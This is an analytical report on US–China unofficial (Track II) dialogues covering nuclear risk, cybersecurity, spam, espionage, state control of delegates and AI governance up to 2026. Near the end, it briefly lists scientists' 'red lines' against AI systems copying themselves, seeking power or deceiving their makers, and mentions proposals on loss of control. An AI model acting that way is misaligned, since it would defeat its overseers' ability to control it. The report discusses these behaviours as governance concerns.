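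Experts and former officials first met on this subject in October 2024 and again in Beijing in October 2025, with some serving Chinese officials present. The organisers then agreed to work for a Chinese review, seek Track 1.5 status and hold a third meeting in about October 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue*. The proposal suits this kind of dialogue well because officials could carry it out on their own, though that also means outsiders might never find out whether they had.

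The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) also runs a series of dialogues on nuclear security (protecting nuclear materials and facilities from theft and sabotage). In July 2026 experts met at a training centre outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier. Official cooperation has since broken down, according to NTI's *NTI, CACDA, and SNSTC Identify Opportunities for China-U.S. Cooperation on Nuclear Security* (2026). Participants discussed AI systems for detecting intruders, new types of reactor and attacks on civilian nuclear plants. The series began in 2018 and has kept specialists in contact, but it has not restored official cooperation.

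On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. They pledged dialogue to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war (Hilotin, *'No winners in nuclear war'*, 2026). Officials had offered little hope of a major deal (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit*, 2026). The three countries are now due to discuss risk reduction, judging by the title of the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

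NTI and its partners had proposed a joint statement by the nuclear powers in 2025, but on fail-safe reviews. The sentence about nuclear war is not evidence of their influence, because Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used it in 1985 and the five nuclear-weapon states repeated it in January 2022.

The three leaders also had more immediate reasons to discuss the subject. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired in February, and China had tested a missile over the Pacific in July, as Perry World House notes in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Atwood and Winkie report in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) that the Trump administration was already pressing China for such visits. Unofficial experts may have helped officials prepare, but the timing of the summit is not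 evidence that they did.

### Was the understanding worth the cost?

Part of the argument for the Beijing and Hawaii series is that it was cheap. The 22 meetings cost $5 million, or about $230,000 each, while the United States spends tens of billions of dollars a year on nuclear forces. If the dialogue had a 1 in 200 chance of preventing a billion-dollar mistake in defence planning, the expected saving would equal its cost. This calculation leaves out the time of the officials who attended, but including it would not change the result much.

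But information saves money only if someone uses it, and Roberts's remark that US policy had not adapted suggests that this was less likely than the quality of the information would imply. Wheeler and Lewis Dunn, a former US arms-control official who wrote another chapter of Roberts's volume, found a similar problem within the dialogue. Participants often returned to old complaints and seldom built on earlier meetings. In 2011, for instance, the American negotiator Linton Brooks proposed that technical experts from both governments jointly analyse how US missile defences would perform against Chinese missiles. Nine years later, Dunn still listed a joint study of missile defence among the missed opportunities.

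Critics can also point out that the dialogue had no visible effect on Chinese nuclear policy. China still promised no first use, refused to disclose the size of its arsenal and stayed out of arms control, as it had in 2004. Then it began to build many more weapons. In June 2021 American researchers reported more than 100 new missile silos in China's western desert. Peach puts the arsenal at about 600 warheads and expects it to reach 1,000 by 2030.

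The build-up also casts doubt on some of what the Americans had learned. Chinese experts had told them for years that China preferred quality to quantity. Those experts may not have known of the new plans, or the leadership may have changed its mind after they spoke. Either way, the dialogue gave Washington no clear warning. As late as 2020, Roberts wrote that the dialogue had not settled the American debate about how China's nuclear forces would develop.

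The Chinese experts' explanations have proved more reliable than their reassurances. At the 2010 Hawaii meeting, Chinese participants called minimum deterrence, the policy of keeping only enough weapons to deter an attack, a "dynamic and relative term", and said the number would depend partly on American missile defences. In July 2025, Chinese participants in Shanghai said that people in China now saw the existing arsenal as too small for minimum deterrence. An American official who remembered the 2010 explanation would have found the build-up less surprising than one who remembered only that China wanted a small force.

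The series was probably worth $5 million for what it taught American officials and specialists, and for the experts it trained in both countries. There is no good evidence that it made either government's nuclear policy safer. Because the series had ended, American experts had few regular meetings at which to ask what the silos were for when they came to light in 2021, although their Chinese counterparts might not have known or been free to say.

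## Technical recommendations and rules of conduct: US–China cyber dialogues

The US–China nuclear meetings mostly gave officials information, but the two countries' unofficial talks on cybersecurity also produced recommendations. Engineers wrote advice on stopping spam that email companies could follow without government approval. Researchers and officials also discussed rules for how states should behave online, which only governments could adopt. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed on one such rule, against hacking to steal commercial secrets, but American pressure explains their agreement better than the talks do.

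### Spam as a first subject

According to *U.S./China Cyber Detente* (Austin 2016), the EastWest Institute, a New York organisation that convened unofficial talks between rival powers, began discussing cyber issues with senior American and Chinese officials in April 2009. Its first joint project with the Internet Society of China, an industry association, dealt with spam. Karl Rauscher, the institute's chief technology officer, led the American experts, and Zhou Yonglin led the Chinese experts. Zhou also ran operations at China's national computer emergency centre, so he was close to the state. The 34 team members included staff from Google, AT&T, Comcast, Tencent, China Telecom and China Unicom.

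Spam was an easy subject to agree on. The Chinese experts compared it to a mouse in the street, which everyone hates. Chinese companies also had a commercial reason to cooperate. When spam came from a Chinese network, foreign operators often blacklisted the network's addresses, which could also block legitimate messages. The Chinese experts thought some American anti-spam organisations were biased against Chinese addresses, and Chinese companies had too few direct contacts abroad to resolve such problems quickly.

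Rauscher and Zhou's *Fighting Spam to Build Trust* (2011) recommends that network operators and email providers in both countries cooperate regularly through a forum and voluntarily adopt 46 best practices. One of these is to use feedback loops across borders. When a customer of an American email company marks a message as spam, the company reports it to the Chinese network that the message came from, which can then find the account or infected computer responsible and cut it off. Two companies can arrange this between themselves, even when their governments are on bad terms.

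### Who used the spam recommendations

Rauscher described the results to Congress in July 2013, at a hearing published as the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Asia* (2013). He said that more than half of the 27 recommendations the institute had made across its cyber projects were being carried out. He also said that an international industry body, the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), had taken on both spam recommendations as part of its continuing work.

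M3AAWG's involvement is plausible because it knew about the project early on. Rauscher previewed the findings at M3AAWG's meeting in Orlando in February 2011, as M3AAWG (2011) announced, and its chairman helped plan how to publicise them. Similarly, the officials who adopted CSCAP's definition of preventive diplomacy had seen it before they formally received it.

But Rauscher was judging his own project, and his measure of success was weak. Companies were already using each of the 46 practices before the team listed it, so a company that followed ten of them in 2013 might have followed the same ten in 2010. Rauscher argued that the results should be compared with zero because nobody else was trying to solve such hard problems, but others had already been working on spam. The Internet Society of China had signed an agreement on it with AOL, eBay, Microsoft and Yahoo, according to the UN's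 telecommunications agency, ITU (2011). China had also joined a regional anti-spam agreement in 2005.

The amount of spam doesn't settle the question either, because it was falling before anyone could have acted on the recommendations. The Japanese internet company IIJ found that spam made up about half of the email it measured in the spring of 2011, far less than a year earlier, and credited police and security specialists who had shut down botnets, the networks of hijacked computers that send most spam. However, China was the largest source of spam at the time, and its share was rising. The anti-spam organisation Spamhaus has since reported that phishing messages still come, in smaller numbers, from China Telecom and China Unicom, which both had staff on the 2011 team.

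The project probably helped American and Chinese specialists get to know one another and gave an existing industry body a reason to work with China. There is no good evidence that it reduced spam. But companies could keep using its recommended practices whatever happened to the dialogue. The EastWest Institute closed in 2021, while M3AAWG is still operating.

Rauscher and Zhou then turned to hacking, and in November 2013 they released the summary of a report with ten recommendations, described in the EastWest Institute's *Harmful Hacking and Other Cyber Challenges* (2013). Much less is known about who used these recommendations. Companies on both sides lose money to spam, but hacking was a harder subject because the governments did some of it themselves, and an industry association had no authority over intelligence agencies.

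### The CSIS–CICIR dialogue

The main unofficial talks on rules of conduct began in December 2009. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, organised them with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing institute tied to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. James Lewis, a former US official who led the American side, told the 2013 hearing that he had been holding "semiformal talks" with the ministry and the Chinese military.

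The meetings were Track 1.5. At the fourth meeting, in Beijing in May 2011, the American group included people from the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments. Chinese officials came from the foreign ministry, the military, the police ministry and the ministry responsible for the internet industry, according to CSIS (2011). Because officials from both sides attended, information could reach both governments without a separate briefing.

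Participants discussed sovereignty over the internet, the use of force, and a state's responsibility for attacks launched from its territory. They also worked through hypothetical cyberattacks, explaining how each side might respond and what help it would expect from the other. A Chinese scholar quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2012) thought Track II work would help build norms for cyberspace from the bottom up. The spam practices were meant to spread in roughly this way, but the approach was less likely to work for espionage, because the agencies that did the hacking had no reason to change until their leaders told them to.

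By the June 2012 meeting, the two sides agreed that limiting cyberattacks was in both countries' interests, but they had no agreement on cyber-espionage, as Lemos (2012) reports in *U.S., China Talks Address Cyber-Weapons, Not Cyber-Spying*. The Americans wanted China to act against people stealing from US companies. The Chinese wanted the United States to give up some of its control over the internet and stop militarising cyberspace. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, who attended, said the two sides had come to understand each other's differences.

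The organisers went further in a joint statement, quoted by Rosenzweig in *US-China Cyber Dialogue*, claiming that their agreements had "directly promoted cybersecurity cooperation between the two countries". The best candidate for such an effect is the official cyber working group that the two governments announced in April 2013, which first met that July. China-US Focus lists the CSIS and EastWest talks among the developments that preceded it, along with years of discussion at the United Nations and a 2011 agreement between the two presidents that cybersecurity was an important issue. American accusations of Chinese hacking had also become much more public by early 2013. The unofficial talks probably prepared some of the officials involved, but the governments had plenty of other reasons to start a working group.

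Lewis was also the rapporteur for a UN group of government experts from 15 countries, including China and the United States. In June 2013, the group agreed that international law applies in cyberspace. The role gave him a direct way to carry ideas from the dialogue into an official text. But he told Congress that China had agreed reluctantly and "after considerable pressure", and he did not credit the dialogue.

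### Wording and willingness in the 2015 commitment

On 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington, he and Obama announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support commercial cyber-espionage. The commitment left both free to spy for national security. It followed a long series of talks, but also a period of growing American pressure.

| Date | Talks | American pressure |
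|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | CSIS–CICIR dialogue begins | |
| June 2012 | Dialogue reaches no agreement on espionage | |
| July 2013 | Official working group first meets | |
| May 2014 | China suspends the working group | Justice Department indicts five Chinese military officers for hacking |
| April 2015 | | Obama authorises sanctions for serious cyberattacks |
| June 2015 | Annual official dialogue ends without a cyber agreement | |
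| August 2015 | | Press reports that sanctions on Chinese companies are being prepared |
| September 2015 | Chinese security chief negotiates in Washington; presidents announce the commitment | Threat of sanctions continues until the visit |

Unofficial talks can supply wording for an agreement like this, including distinctions and draft clauses. They can also make leaders willing to accept an agreement they would otherwise refuse. Each effect needs its own evidence. If negotiators had copied a clause from a CSIS–CICIR paper, that would show where they got the wording, but not why Xi was willing to accept it.

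The commitment depends on distinguishing spying for national security from stealing secrets to help companies. American officials had been making that distinction for years. Obama made it in public, and Lewis told Congress that Washington had always told China military espionage was "a two way street". Negotiators therefore didn't need to get the distinction from the dialogue, though Chinese officials who attended probably heard it explained there too, which may have made the 2015 negotiation a little easier.

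There is even less reason to think the talks made China willing to give up cyber theft. In July 2013 Lewis told another House committee, in *Cyber Espionage and the Theft of U.S. Intellectual Property and Technology* (2013), that China seemed unwilling to stop "absent significant pressure". He recommended long-term diplomacy backed by measures such as financial sanctions, visa restrictions and possibly indictments. His doubts are convincing because he led the unofficial dialogue and had a reason to say that talking was working. What he learned from Chinese participants may have strengthened his case for pressure, although he based it mainly on American efforts in the 1990s to stop China from spreading weapons technology.

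The timing also suggests that pressure mattered more than the unofficial talks. Segal (2015) noted that the official dialogue in June 2015 ended with 127 listed outcomes but no agreement on cyberspace. The presidents announced one three months later. There is no known change in the unofficial talks that summer, but the threat of sanctions, which could have spoiled Xi's visit, had become much more serious. The effect of the indictments is harder to judge. China responded to them by suspending the working group, and 16 months passed before the commitment. The indictments probably helped mainly by making the later threat of sanctions more believable.

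One argument that the talks influenced policy is that they drew attention to China's economic dependence on the United States. Austin, who worked for the EastWest Institute, points out that participants in the CSIS talks discussed this dependence. He judged in 2016 that China felt obliged to cooperate in cyberspace rather than risk its economic ties. If Chinese participants had persuaded their leaders that those ties were at risk, the dialogue would have made an agreement more attractive. But China's leaders already knew how much they traded with the United States, and the threat of sanctions was a stronger reminder than the talks could be.

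Better wording changes a government's decision only in close cases, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose stolen secrets are worth 10 to a government, and refusing to stop would do 6 worth of damage to its foreign relations. A well-written text that saves it some embarrassment is worth another 1, which brings the benefit of agreeing to 7, so the government refuses. If there is also a 50 percent chance of sanctions that would do 10 worth of damage, agreeing is worth 11 even without the better text, so the government agrees. If the chance of sanctions were 35 percent, the text would change the decision by raising the benefit of agreeing from 9.5 to 10.5.

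The two governments would very probably have made the 2015 commitment without the unofficial talks, but probably not that September without the threat of sanctions. In the spam project, by contrast, the companies were already willing, so good technical advice had a much better chance of being used.

### What happened to the commitment

At first, the commitment seemed to work. Several American security experts saw less Chinese state hacking of private companies in the months that followed, according to the EastWest Institute's *China-U.S. Relations in Cyberspace*. But the hackers were also covering their tracks more carefully, so the actual decline may have been smaller than it appeared.

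*An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* (Segal 2017) reports that by November 2017 the US side had used a CSIS–CICIR meeting to warn of "backsliding". Chinese hackers seemed to be targeting technologies with both civilian and military uses. A government that steals a jet engine design can say it wanted the engine for its air force, even if a state-owned manufacturer also benefits. More precise wording might have narrowed this loophole, but China would have had to accept it. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two hackers whom it linked to the Ministry of State Security, and said China had violated the commitment.

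The two governments set up new official talks in 2015 instead of reviving the suspended working group. Ministers met three times on cybercrime, the third time in Washington in December 2016 (Xinhua, *Third China-U.S. cybersecurity ministerial dialogue yields positive outcomes*, 2016). A separate group on rules of conduct first met in May 2016, and the State Department expected it to meet at least twice a year, according to IBTimes UK. In April 2017, Donald Trump and Xi replaced the cybercrime talks with a broader dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which lapsed during Trump's first term. Concern about AI-enabled cyberattacks later helped bring about the official talks of 2026.

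The ministerial talks had one practical result similar to the spam project, an email address for reporting incidents. The governments took almost nine months to set it up, and some observers mocked them for it. Chinese participants later told Segal that the two sides had used the address for more than 2,000 incidents, mostly involving botnets, counterfeit websites and website security flaws. Police and technical agencies could deal with these problems without settling what spies were allowed to do. The figure comes from the Chinese side and doesn't show how many incidents were resolved.

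The CSIS–CICIR dialogue outlasted the official working group. It held its tenth round in January 2017 and met again that November, after the change of administration in Washington. Harvard's Belfer Center and a Chinese institute with military ties held a separate Track II dialogue on the risk of cyber conflict. Participants worked through a hypothetical third-party attack on critical infrastructure, as the Belfer Center's *U.S.-China Cybersecurity Group Explores Mutual Interests, Goals* describes. *Check Your Expectations* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2017) notes that the Beijing nuclear dialogue also took up rules for cyberspace.

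### What participants thought

Segal's accounts are the most useful public evaluations of the CSIS–CICIR talks because he described both their successes and their failures. In *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2017), he reported that the January round had covered little new ground on relations between the two countries. He still thought the talks had value and would matter more if the Trump administration ended the official ones.

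In the January discussion, Chinese participants candidly told the Americans that the public evidence had not convinced them that Russia hacked the Democratic National Committee. Some also said the American response was too late and too weak to deter anyone. US officials could have used these remarks to judge how their response looked to another rival, but it is not known whether they did.

The talks were off the record, so Segal did not name the speakers. Most published evaluations are by Americans, and they reveal little about what CICIR told Chinese leaders. A CICIR memo written before the sanctions threat and recommending a ban on commercial theft would greatly strengthen the case that the dialogue mattered in 2015, but China is unlikely to release one even if it exists.

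Participants made the least progress on military cyber operations. Segal feared that a misunderstanding could turn a conflict online into a shooting war, because the two countries had no clear thresholds or ways to signal their intentions. Chinese analysts had written about these dangers, but when Americans asked about their articles in November 2017, the Chinese side told them to rely on official documents, which gave no guidance. The Chinese also rejected new talks between the two militaries, which Segal attributed partly to continuing anger over the 2014 indictments. If he was right, the pressure that helped secure a promise on commercial theft also made it harder to discuss how to prevent a war.

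## Government control of unofficial participants

The Chinese institute in the CSIS cyber talks was tied to China's Ministry of State Security (MSS). A book review in the Hamiltonian Journal describes the institute as the ministry's 11th Bureau. James Lewis, who led the American side, knew about the tie, but foreign participants in other dialogues have not always known whom they were talking to.

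Participants usually hope to bring new ideas to their governments, but a government that controls its participants can also use a dialogue to send a message to other governments. Officials decide what they want foreigners to believe and have a scholar or retired general present it as a private opinion. The foreign participants report this opinion to their own officials, who may trust it more than an embassy statement.

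### How governments direct participants

The simplest way for a government to control unofficial participants is to choose who attends. The Soviet Union chose, briefed and debriefed its Pugwash delegates. According to Wheeler, Chinese participants in security dialogues have told Americans that they hold regular coordination sessions beforehand. He adds that China was reluctant to send its best-informed strategists, and that those who came were expert at avoiding questions they did not want to answer, such as when China might join arms control negotiations. In unofficial talks with the Soviet Union and Russia, Americans likewise rarely learned what the government wanted to keep from them.

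A government can also control the institutes that organise the meetings. Some Chinese institutes are tied to a ministry or the armed forces, as were both main Chinese partners in the nuclear talks. President Dmitry Medvedev ordered the creation of the Russian International Affairs Council in 2010. The foreign ministry was among its founders, and the council has since held many dialogues with Western institutes. In April 2022 the Russian government closed the Moscow office of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, which left Western organisers with fewer independent partners.

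Officials may question participants after a meeting. This is one of the usual ways a dialogue's results reach a government, but it can also be used to gather intelligence. During the Cold War, a CIA office interviewed American scientists and business people who had travelled to communist countries. An intelligence officer may want to know what foreign delegates said about missiles, and also which of them have access to secrets or doubt their own government.

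Funders can shape the agenda without telling participants what to say. A Pentagon agency provided almost all the American money for the Beijing and Hawaii nuclear dialogues (Pacific Forum, 2024) and wanted them to lead to official talks. An organiser who depends on a single funder has good reason to propose subjects that funder cares about.

Democratic governments have less power over private citizens but can restrict diplomats and serving officials. In 2019 the United States began requiring Chinese diplomats to give notice before meeting American research institutes. Delaney and Churchill reported that this was a response to Chinese rules requiring American diplomats to get permission to meet academics.

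The American side has also been less coordinated. Wheeler found that nobody inside or outside the US government regularly kept track of the unofficial security dialogues in Asia. When the Pentagon agency brought together experts on these talks in 2008, many had never met one another. If Chinese delegates had given the same prepared message in several dialogues, the Americans might have mistaken the repetition for independent confirmation.

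### The China Reform Forum

The best-documented case of such control is the China Reform Forum, a Beijing think tank that presented itself as reformist and close to China's leaders. The Australian researcher Alex Joske concluded in his 2022 book *Spies and Lies* that a bureau of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) had run the forum from the start. He used open sources and interviews with intelligence officers, according to a review in The Cipher Brief.

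In *'Spies and Lies'* (Kuo, 2023), an interview about the book, Joske said that MSS officers posed as the forum's scholars and leaders. They told foreigners that China would "inevitably" become a democracy and offered to introduce them to Chinese leaders and other supposed reformers. Many foreign visitors in the early 2000s thought the forum was unusually influential. The US embassy treated many of these officers as sources and quoted them in dozens of cables. Joske said the same officers were also running agents in the United States and trying to blackmail or corrupt some of the scholars they met.

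The forum's best-known message was that China would rise peacefully. Zheng Bijian, the Communist Party official who chaired the forum, set out the idea in a speech in November 2003. Henry Kissinger called it a "quasi-official policy statement", according to The National Interest's *How Spies Spread the Myth of China’s Peaceful Rise*. In 2008, Chinese participants in the nuclear talks were still using the phrase to explain why China would not build many more weapons.

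Joske has strong evidence about who ran the forum and what foreigners believed about it, but much weaker evidence that the forum changed American policy. Joske says contact with the forum was part of why Washington began urging China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international order. Robert Zoellick, the deputy secretary of state, did mention Zheng in the 2005 speech that introduced the phrase, so the message had reached a senior official. But Zoellick used the speech to ask more of China, and he could have done that without meeting Zheng.

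In *How China's Spies Fooled an America That Wanted to be Fooled*, the law professor Julian Ku (2023) makes the main case for doubt. He accepts that China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) penetrated almost every kind of high-level contact between American elites and China, but doubts that American policy would have been different otherwise. He argues that after the attacks of September 2001, American officials were preoccupied with terrorism and two wars, and good relations with China suited them. China's behavior also fitted the MSS's message, since it was not yet actively pursuing its claims in the South China Sea.

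Ku raises the usual problem of attribution, which applies to intelligence officers as much as to conveners. Intelligence officers also have reason to tell their superiors that an operation worked.

Joske's research also leaves open whether "peaceful rise" was false when Zheng said it. An intelligence agency can promote its government's real policy. China's president and premier used the phrase for a few months before switching to "peaceful development" in 2004. They may have meant it and changed their minds later. Either way, Americans who heard the message from both the forum and Chinese officials did not have two independent sources.

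### Spying and official warnings

Dialogues are useful to intelligence officers partly because of who attends. Many participants have held security clearances, and some will return to government.

On 3 June 2026 the FBI and its counterparts in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned about Chinese military intelligence officers who recruit people online while posing as employees of think tanks, consultancies or recruitment firms. Their bulletin, *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, lists academics and think-tank staff among the targets. A recruiter advertises for a foreign policy analyst and asks applicants for a trial report on a topic such as regional defence. The recruiter then says the client needs more privileged information and usually moves the conversation to an encrypted app. Pay ranges from a few hundred to several thousand dollars a report.

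Berger's *U.S., Five Eyes Issue Joint Notice on China Spying* (2026) reported that China's embassy in London called the allegations "entirely fabricated". Four days after the bulletin, the MSS issued a similar warning that foreign agencies were recruiting people in China through paid research, according to Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography, research tasks* (2026).

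The Western bulletin is about online job offers and does not mention Track II. A 2017 court filing is more directly relevant. In it, the FBI alleged that MSS officers in Shanghai had used the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences as cover. The academy co-hosted the July 2025 dialogue on strategic stability. The filing is not evidence against anyone who attended, but American participants would have been wise to assume that the MSS might learn what they said.

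The main new American restrictions had a different purpose. In July 2025 the Pentagon suspended its participation in think-tank events (Axios, *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy*, 2025). Its spokesman said it would vet each event to avoid lending credibility to those that "run counter to the values of this administration" (Bertuca, *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events*, 2025). A September memo let the department turn down organisations that it thought had not behaved professionally, although the department also promised to engage with institutions that disagreed with it (Axios, *Scoop*, 2025). These rules covered outside engagements in general and did not single out Track II, but they could still affect Track 1.5 meetings by letting the Pentagon decide which invitations its officials accept.

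China's security agencies have discouraged participation more directly. In *Beijing has impeded efforts to increase academic exchanges*, Han reports that US officials said the Ministry of State Security had linked academic exchanges to "foreign espionage activities", which made Chinese academics less interested in them. If independent scholars stay away, a larger share of those who still attend will have official approval.

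### Why state ties can help

Delegates close to the state are less independent, but they have officials to report to. In October 2025 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit organisation, held its 15th annual Track II security dialogue with the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, the military-linked partner in the earlier nuclear talks. The Committee also met senior Chinese officials, and an independent Chinese group would probably have found those meetings harder to arrange.

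American officials also use visiting scholars to reach Beijing. The South China Morning Post reported that when a group from Peking University came to Washington, the State Department's top official for East Asia and the White House's China director both spoke to them. The two Americans were probably speaking partly to the Chinese officials who would hear about it afterwards.

Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy* points out that even spying can help transfer, because it moves ideas to officials quickly. An MSS officer who accurately reports what worries an American admiral gives China's leaders useful information. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), some former American officials similarly argue that official AI talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

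State control therefore does the least harm when a dialogue is meant to exchange information or messages, and more when participants need to come up with new proposals, because a delegate who has to keep to a brief can't explore an unfamiliar compromise.

### Telling a probe from a script

Delegates may present a probe or a scripted position as a personal opinion. A probe is an idea that officials want to test on the other side without committing themselves. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in a US–China dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" over ideas explored this way. A scripted position is a line that the delegate is there to repeat.

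A probe usually contains something the government has not said in public, often with a condition attached, such as an offer to give notice of missile launches if the other side does the same. The speaker wants a reaction and may bring a revised version to the next meeting after consulting officials. A delegate with a script, by contrast, tends to give the same answer to every objection.

Disagreement within a delegation is some evidence that its members are speaking for themselves. Roberts saw a variety of views within both the American and Chinese groups in 2020. Apparent frankness is weaker evidence, because the MSS officers at the China Reform Forum won trust by posing as reformers.

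Repetition can also mislead. Suppose a delegate is twice as likely to give a certain assurance when it is true as when it is false. Hearing it from five delegates who reached that view independently multiplies the odds that it is true by 2⁵, or 32. If all five learned the line at the same coordination session, hearing it from all of them only doubles the odds, the same as hearing it from one.

The best test of whether a government backs what an unofficial participant says is to ask for something only that government can provide, as Abu Ala did at Oslo when he asked Israel to send an official. If that is too much to ask, a serving official could repeat the idea through an embassy. Founders Pledge also recommends that organisers debrief participants about possible false claims and tell officials which claims had no supporting evidence. Ku advises continuing to meet but applying an "MSS discount"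 to what most Chinese participants say.

### Unofficial talks as a substitute

A government can use unofficial talks to avoid official ones, as China seems to have done in the nuclear dialogue. Its delegates can hear the other side's explanations and report them back without committing the government to anything.

This is harmful only if the government would otherwise have agreed to official talks. Suppose unofficial talks are worth 6 to a government, and official talks are worth 4 after allowing for what it would have to disclose. It will choose the unofficial talks, and if they ended, it would switch to official ones. But if official talks are worth −2 to it, ending the unofficial ones leaves no talks. China's long delay in starting official talks after the nuclear dialogue ended fits the second case better.

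The US–China dialogue on nuclear security is a different kind of substitute. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *When Official Channels Close, Track IIs Keep Diplomacy Moving* presents it as a way to continue technical cooperation when officials can't easily meet. One organiser is the Chinese state body that runs the training centre where the experts met in July 2026. The dialogue lets that body keep exchanging expertise with Americans without official cooperation. This may reduce the pressure to restore official cooperation, but there is no sign that ending the dialogue would restore it.

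### Private views mistaken for policy

Participants can also mistake a private remark for an official offer. The clearest example is an unofficial contact outside Track II. On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the American reporter John Scali had lunch with Aleksandr Feklisov, the KGB's chief officer in Washington. Scali told the State Department that Moscow might remove its missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. President Kennedy's advisers took this as an offer from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, which influenced how they read a letter from him that arrived that evening.

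Historians have found no evidence that Moscow authorised the proposal, and each man later said the other had suggested it. Mistaking it for an official offer did little damage because Khrushchev's letter pointed towards a similar deal. If he had wanted something else, the Americans might have based their plans on an offer he had never made.

The American organisers of the nuclear dialogue made a similar but less dangerous mistake. Chinese participants had said they would recommend official talks, so the organisers prepared to draft an agenda for those talks.

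State control makes foreigners more likely to mistake a retired general's own opinion for a signal from the leadership, because those who know that Beijing approves its delegates may assume that it also approves everything those delegates say. An official who later reads about such a remark needs to know who made it, in what capacity, and whether anyone in office has repeated it.

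## Unofficial AI dialogues and the US–China agreements of 2024 and 2026

The US–China agreements of 2024 and 2026 contain ideas about AI that experts from both countries had already discussed in private. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI and to set up a channel through which each government can warn the other about serious AI incidents. A participant in the unofficial dialogues credits them with the first agreement. The second resembles a measure that another participant had proposed in public four months earlier. The dialogues may have helped with both, but the governments also had strong reasons of their own to agree.

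### The dialogues and what they produced

The longest-running of the AI dialogues, on AI and national security, began in October 2019. The Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, holds it with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing. According to *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a China Focus student essay by Yaqi Li, the dialogue has held twelve rounds with nearly 40 experts, and two private foundations fund it. The American participants include Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, who both worked in the Obama White House. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, is one of the leading Chinese participants.

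The dialogue's main public output is a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms used in national security. The two institutes published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. Li considers it more precise than anything the US government has written on the subject, but points out that it has no route into the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which works on American technical standards. The AI glossary has no known official successor, whereas the nuclear glossary that American and Chinese scientists published in 2008 probably helped produce an official one seven years later.

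The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists rather than former officials, much as Pugwash did. The Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, has convened five meetings since October 2023, in England, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists agreed on five "red lines" for AI systems: copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and deceiving their makers. In Venice that September, they proposed that national AI safety authorities agree on incident reporting and contingency plans. The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 dealt with deception by AI systems. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, attended.

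Li argues that these statements carry authority because the scientists who write them also advise their governments. Advising gives the scientists access to officials, as it did for the Soviet members of Pugwash, but that access isn't evidence that officials used the red lines. None of the red lines appears in the published summaries of the 2024 and 2026 agreements.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations runs a separate Track II dialogue on the digital economy. Former officials, academics and people from industry met for its eighth round in Beijing in late October 2025, while Trump and Xi were meeting in South Korea. Their joint text, the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), is the most useful document for testing whether ideas from unofficial talks reach official policy, because it is dated and specific and both delegations endorsed it.

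The participants asked the two governments to begin official talks on AI safety and security, focused on AI testing methods that each side could recognise. They also wanted the governments to promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres. They proposed a high-level dialogue on "loss of control", in which humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Leading AI companies and safety experts would take part, and the dialogue would continue despite disputes between the governments. The participants noted that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so officials who agree to discuss it may have different subjects in mind.

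Many such meetings were taking place by September 2026. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) appeared six days before the two presidents were due to talk in Washington. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, told NPR that she had joined several substantive Track II discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing that summer. The Center for Strategic and International Studies was running an economic dialogue that included AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, was taking part in talks on military AI.

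Sacks heard "a sense of shared vulnerability" in these meetings. Shanahan noticed that Chinese participants now admitted China was behind in some areas but thought AI was too important not to discuss. American officials still worried about cyberattacks and loss of control, while Chinese officials worried about regime stability and China's ability to make its own hardware. Experts therefore expected few concrete results from the unofficial talks.

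The participants know that outsiders doubt the value of these meetings. In CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast Xiao hosted in May, she and her guests discussed whether Track II was "merely talking".

### Why the Geneva talks achieved little

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks the previous November, at their summit in Woodside, California. The delegations issued no joint statement, and there was no second meeting.

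Hass called the Geneva talks "shambolic" in his 2026 Brookings podcast with Edelman. He said the diplomats had not prepared, so the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and goals. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI and China's misuse of the technology. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on advanced chip sales, which the US government considered a national security matter and did not intend to negotiate.

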